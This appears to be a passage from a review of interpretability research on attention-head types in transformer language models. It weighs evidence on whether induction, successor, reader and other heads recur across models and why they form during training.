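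Researchers tested the reader heads by changing the class of a sentence in the prompt and copying the outputs of 20 of these heads from the changed prompt into the original. With rare words as labels, this reproduced about 60 per cent of the full effect of changing the sentence in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and 45 per cent in Llama. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads in SmolLM3 and Llama had much smaller effects. All three models therefore have groups of heads that pass on the label matching the new sentence.

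The components that the readers work with are only partly the same across models. In Qwen and SmolLM3, nearly two thirds of the readers' effect passes through later heads and MLPs. In Llama, fixing the inputs to these later components did not reduce the effect at all, so its readers seem to write directly to the logits. The link from the duplicate-token heads to the readers also varies. In all three models, removing the duplicate-token heads weakened the signal that a label had repeated, but the answers changed as the account predicts only in Qwen.

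Heads with the same attention score also do different things in different models. In Llama, the heads with the highest induction scores keep the reader heads' attention on the first token when no label repeats, and removing them raises the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by about 1 nat. In Qwen, removing the heads with the highest induction scores affected the signal for repeated labels much less than removing the duplicate-token heads did.

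Gao and Gao separate features that any transformer would need for the task from those that training could have arranged differently. For example, attention weights must add up to 1, so a reader head with nothing to copy must still attend to some position. Finding such a position in every model is therefore weak evidence of universality. Gao and Gao also expect reader heads in any transformer that does the task, but they treat the brakes as a product of training, so finding the same brakes across models is stronger evidence. For this one task, the evidence supports the claim about damage and part of the claim about partners.

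### Heads that many tasks depend on

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for important heads without starting from an attention pattern. They tested three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models. Instead of removing heads one at a time, they removed a different random set in each run and fitted the equation

$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j .$$

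Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing that head. The fitting method favours solutions in which most of the $x_j$ are zero. It could find important heads in Llama-3.1-8B in about 100 runs, whereas testing every head separately takes 1,024. The equation ignores interactions between heads, so the method can miss a head if another head compensates for its removal.

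In all six models, removing the five heads selected for mathematics lowered accuracy on word problems by between 23 and 61 points and general performance by at most 1.3 points. Each model therefore concentrates some of its arithmetic in a few heads. But the search selects heads by how much removing them hurts performance, so it does not show that the heads in different models do arithmetic in the same way.

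The researchers also found "universal" heads, which affect several kinds of task. Removing one of these, L1H29, from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on general tests. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on word problems. On one of the two coding tests, it answered every problem with the same function for testing prime numbers. All three Llama models and the two larger Qwen models have universal heads, always in the first two layers.

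The label fits the Qwen heads less well. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing L0H3 lowered scores by more than 40 points in both mathematics and coding but by only 5 on the general tests, and raised them by 21 points on rhyming and swearing. The Llama models may match because the smaller one inherited weights from the larger, in which case the two do not count as separate evidence of universality. Llama-3.1-8B has universal heads at L0H31, L1H29 and L1H31, and Llama-3.2-1B has them at the same three places and at L0H29. If each position in a layer were equally likely, a match this close would happen by chance about one time in 8,000.

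The universal heads sit at similar depths, and removing them does similar damage within the Llama models, but nobody has shown that they produce the same output. Bair and colleagues found that L0H31 in Llama-3.1-8B attends overwhelmingly to the start of the text. That would make it a first-token head in layer 0, where Xu found none in the models of the other study. Removing L0H31 may do damage because later layers depend on a signal about the start of the text, but the researchers have not established the mechanism.

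### Shared attention patterns without shared heads

An attention pattern can also recur in many models and have little to do with how they solve a task. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". Among the heads whose activity best matched brain recordings from people doing the same task, they found novelty heads, which attend to the item that appears once, and repetition heads, which attend to items that repeat. When they grouped each model's heads separately, a novelty pattern appeared in all 17 models and a repetition pattern in 13.

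The researchers then removed heads in order of how well they matched each pattern. Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11 points more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing novelty heads did less harm than removing random ones. With 30 per cent of all heads removed, accuracy was about 14 points higher than after removing as many random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, novelty heads were no more important than random heads on any of eight other tasks.

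The novelty pattern therefore recurs very reliably, but it does not identify the heads that these tasks depend on. The definition is also so broad that nearly half of all heads in the average model meet it, so finding some in every model is not surprising. Pinier and colleagues use the names only to describe attention, and their evidence on recurrence supports only that use.

A larger survey measured attention without separating it by head. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, calculated how much attention each token $j$ receives from all the heads in a model:

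$$a_j \propto \sum_h \sum_{i \ge j} A^{h}_{ij}\,\big\lVert W^{h}_{OV}\,x_j \big\rVert .$$

The last factor is the size of what head $h$ writes when it attends to that token, so attention that writes almost nothing counts for little. Across 67 models and 850 documents, one model's ranking of tokens had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. The correlation with the consensus for a different document was 0.02, so the agreement depends on the text.

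This striking agreement doesn't show that the models contain the same types of head. One model could have a single head that attends to a name while another divides the same attention among ten heads, and the totals would match. Maiorca and colleagues also measured each head's share of the total. Heads in different models have no natural pairing, so they had to group heads by depth. The correlation between models with different architectures was then only 0.37, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the documents within the same model.

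The researchers offer an explanation for the agreement that does not involve heads. If two models make similar predictions, and those predictions change smoothly when the input changes slightly, the models must respond to each input token in similar ways. The total attention a token receives roughly tracks how much it influences the predictions. The researchers also measured this influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model without attention heads, and it matched the transformers' attention totals about as well as the influence measured in a transformer did.

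## Why the same head types form during training

Separately trained models could develop the same head types because they learn from similar text, share an architecture, or find some solutions before others during training. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed the text, the architecture or the random starting weights.

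### When induction and successor heads appear

Olsson and colleagues tracked in-context learning during the training of dozens of models. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability developed in a narrow window, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed about constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump there.

They also changed the architecture, which moved the bump to a different point in training. The induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning moved with it. The match in timing is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but the new architecture might have shifted some third development that both depend on. The experiment also doesn't explain why the heads form so suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) noted in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that researchers still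 knew relatively little about how these heads emerge.

One plausible reason is that the circuit needs two heads. A previous-token head's marks help with copying only once a later head uses them, and the later head has nothing to use until the marks exist. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu found that the outputs of all five induction heads began to vary strongly with the text between steps 800 and 1,000. Previous-token heads reached the same level between steps 800 and 4,600, so at least one had reached it by the time the induction heads did.

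For successor heads, Gould and colleagues did not observe a consistent phase change like the one for induction heads. They plotted the highest successor score of any head at successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) for three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and a GPT-2 Medium trained at Stanford.

The gradual rise in the score doesn't show that successor heads learn slowly. The score pools eight kinds of sequence, so a head that learned numbers, letters and months suddenly, but at different times, could have a score that rises gradually. The jumps might also come at different points in different models. And since the curve follows the best head at each checkpoint, one head could replace another without a visible break. A short jump could also be hard to see on a plot of the whole training run. Pythia models train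 on about 300 billion tokens, so a window as long as the one for induction heads would take up less than 1 per cent of the run.

Gould and colleagues present these curves as further evidence that successor heads help lower the training loss. This evidence is weak, because the loss falls during training anyway and many components improve at the same time. The ablations on the Pile support the claim much better.

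### The same job, carried out by different heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined eight to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50 appeared within the first 6 billion tokens in Pythia and the first 10 billion in OLMo. OLMoE already had them at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

Many of these early induction heads were no longer induction heads at the end of training. Pythia went from five induction heads to three, with only two in both sets. OLMoE went from five to four, again with two in common, and OLMo went from one to three. The sets are so small that a single head changes the overlap a lot, but some heads did change greatly in selectivity. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads, L7H15 and L6H1, fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

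The first set also depends on which checkpoints Xu sampled. Another table in the paper lists a head in Pythia with a selectivity of 125 after only 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads had therefore formed before the checkpoint that Xu treats as the first, so the overlap with the earliest heads could be higher or lower.

To find out whether the former induction heads still mattered, Xu removed them from the final models and measured the models' accuracy on "A B … A" patterns of random tokens. The table gives the change in percentage points.

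| Heads removed | Earlier role | Final role | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in Pythia 1B | Induction | First token | +0.3 |
| L10H2 in OLMoE | Induction | First token | −0.3 |
| L6H1 in OLMoE | Induction | Duplicate token | −3.1 |
| L3H15 in OLMoE | Duplicate token | Duplicate token | −3.2 |

Earlier, removing the three Pythia heads had lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. Heads that turned into first-token heads therefore stopped contributing to the circuit, while L6H1 stayed useful in another role. A loss of 3 points is large here because the intact models completed only 4 to 5 per cent of these patterns correctly. Removing random heads from the same layer as L3H15 lowered accuracy by about half a point.

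OLMoE is the only one of the three models in which an induction head became a duplicate-token head. Xu explains this by saying that detecting the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction, but the usual two-head circuit doesn't need a duplicate-token head. OLMoE may have a second route, in which a duplicate-token head passes on the position of the earlier copy and a later head attends to the token after it. The ablations show that these heads matter, but not how they contribute.

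Other studies also found that a function can persist while the heads performing it change. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that in Pythia models, different heads can take over a component's role during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads.

These changes make sense if training rewards a model for performing a function, regardless of which head performs it. Similar training could then produce the same head types in every model, but not necessarily in the same places. First-token heads are an exception, since in all three of Xu's models a head that became a first-token head stayed one.

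### Training on a task that requires copying

If the need to copy from context is enough to produce induction heads, they should form even when the training data contains no language. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, tested this with sequences of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. For each sequence, they picked a hidden position $t_0$ and gave the model a query $q$ related only to the vector at that position. The model had to predict a target $v$ that depends on the next vector:

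$$q = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon .$$

The matrices $C$ and $W$ are fixed, and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. Every sequence has new vectors, so the model can't memorise which vector follows which. It has to find the match and copy what comes after it.

Gonon and colleagues trained transformers with designs based on GPT-2 and Llama 3, ranging from 2 to 32 layers. Every model that solved the task developed previous-token heads and, in a later layer, induction heads. The loss stayed flat, dropped sharply, then flattened again, and the scores for both types of head rose to almost 1 during the drop. Poor training settings could delay this change or prevent the model from learning.

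The circuit also worked on other data. The researchers retrained only a model's input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and froze everything between them. The model adapted quickly, which suggests that its heads had learned a general way to match and copy.

The experiment shows that induction heads can form without particular facts about language. It doesn't show that the need to copy produces them in ordinary training, because Gonon and colleagues designed the task to rule out other solutions. They point out that in similar tasks, the circuit may not form if the model memorises a small set of possible matches or recognises the right position by some other sign. Natural text allows both memorisation and copying, but it repeats new names and phrases that a model can't have memorised.

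In a different test, Xu changed the text after the heads had formed, by continuing to train the 124-million-parameter model on a second collection of web text. The same five induction heads passed the threshold before and after the change. Both collections are English web text and the second stage was short, so the result shows that the heads are stable under a mild change but gives little evidence about which text they need in order to form.

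Successor heads plausibly form because training text contains ordered sequences such as numbered lists, dates and chapter headings. Researchers could test this directly by training one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the names of the months shuffled. If the order in the text produces the behaviour, the second model's successor head should still increment numbers but not months. If both models failed on months, the test would need larger models.

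### Learning one pattern at a time

Similar text might also lead models to learn the same patterns in the same order. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied this in a one-layer transformer with three heads. Each token in their artificial data depends on the 12 tokens before it, split into three groups of four positions:

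$$x_t \sim \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \alpha_i\, x_{t-i}\right).$$

Here $I(k)$ is a group of positions, the $\alpha_i$ are the weights used to average the tokens in it, and the matrix $A_k$ turns that average into logits. The larger $A_k$ is, the more the group influences the next token. An ideal model would have a separate head for each group.

At first, all three heads attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. When the groups were equally influential, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together, so training had two stages instead of three. Models trained on too little data also went through fewer stages.

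Small differences in the starting weights allow heads to learn different patterns. When Yüksel and colleagues gave all the heads identical starting weights, the model learned only the first pattern. The data can therefore determine which patterns a model learns and in what order, while chance affects which head learns each one. That would explain why Xu's six models with different seeds all learned to repeat a codeword but used different heads. The explanation is incomplete for induction and successor heads, because the patterns in Yüksel's experiment depend only on position and a single layer can learn them.

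*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes stages in a task closer to induction. The model first gives every token the same probability, then predicts from how often each token has occurred in the context, and then switches rapidly to predicting from which token follows which. The simpler, frequency-based solution delays the final one. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, models must infer a task from examples instead of just copying, and they go through several phases with a different circuit in each. Circuits therefore do not always form in a single abrupt change.

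The group-operation networks of Chughtai and colleagues did not reliably learn the simpler families of matrices, which is evidence against the idea that models converge because they all learn the simplest solution first. In the experiment by Yüksel and colleagues, the three patterns were about equally complex, so the order in which the models learned them came from how much each pattern affects the next token. Models may learn the same patterns when those patterns clearly improve their predictions, and differ where several solutions work about equally well.

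### Effects of architecture

Some architectures cannot form certain types of head. A one-layer transformer, for example, has no induction heads, no matter how repetitive its training text is. Gonon and colleagues also trained attention-free models on their copying task with similar resources, and these did substantially worse than transformers.

Among models that can form a given head type, the architecture may affect when it forms. In OLMo, the share of first-token heads jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, which Xu says was trained on the same data, it rose more gradually, from 42 per cent at 104 billion tokens to 76 per cent at the end of training. Xu attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, but with only one run of each model, ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

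Xu also compares Pythia with OLMo to estimate the effect of the training text. The share in Pythia rose gradually to 58 per cent. However, the two models also differ in other ways, including design details and training length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

Induction heads formed long before most of the first-token heads in both OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion training tokens, but first-token heads didn't make up half of its heads until 264 billion. For OLMoE, the figures are 20 billion and 419 billion. A single change in how the models use attention therefore can't explain both types.

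#### Five induction heads in one layer

Architecture might also determine where heads form. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) studied multi-head latent attention, a design that DeepSeek introduced to save memory. Each layer compresses the residual stream into a short vector, and all the heads in the layer compute their values and most of each key from that vector instead of from the stream. A separate part of each key carries position.

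Their model has 114 million parameters and 24 layers with eight heads each. All five induction heads they found were in layer 12, with scores between 0.19 and 0.25. They suggest that induction needs keys and values that work together, and that sharing one layer's compressed vector makes this more efficient.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. S and colleagues trained one model from one seed and did not compare it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and training. They acknowledge both limits and call the explanation a hypothesis. They also measured attention on short children's stories after fine-tuning the model on such stories, so the scores may not match those from repeated random tokens.

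Induction heads can cluster without any compression. In Xu's 124-million-parameter model, which uses ordinary attention, four of the five induction heads are in layer 8 and the fifth is in layer 7. To test whether the compressed vector causes clustering, researchers could train several models with compression and several with ordinary attention on the same text, then compare how widely the induction heads spread across layers. If the heads cluster just as tightly with ordinary attention, the compressed vector is not the cause.
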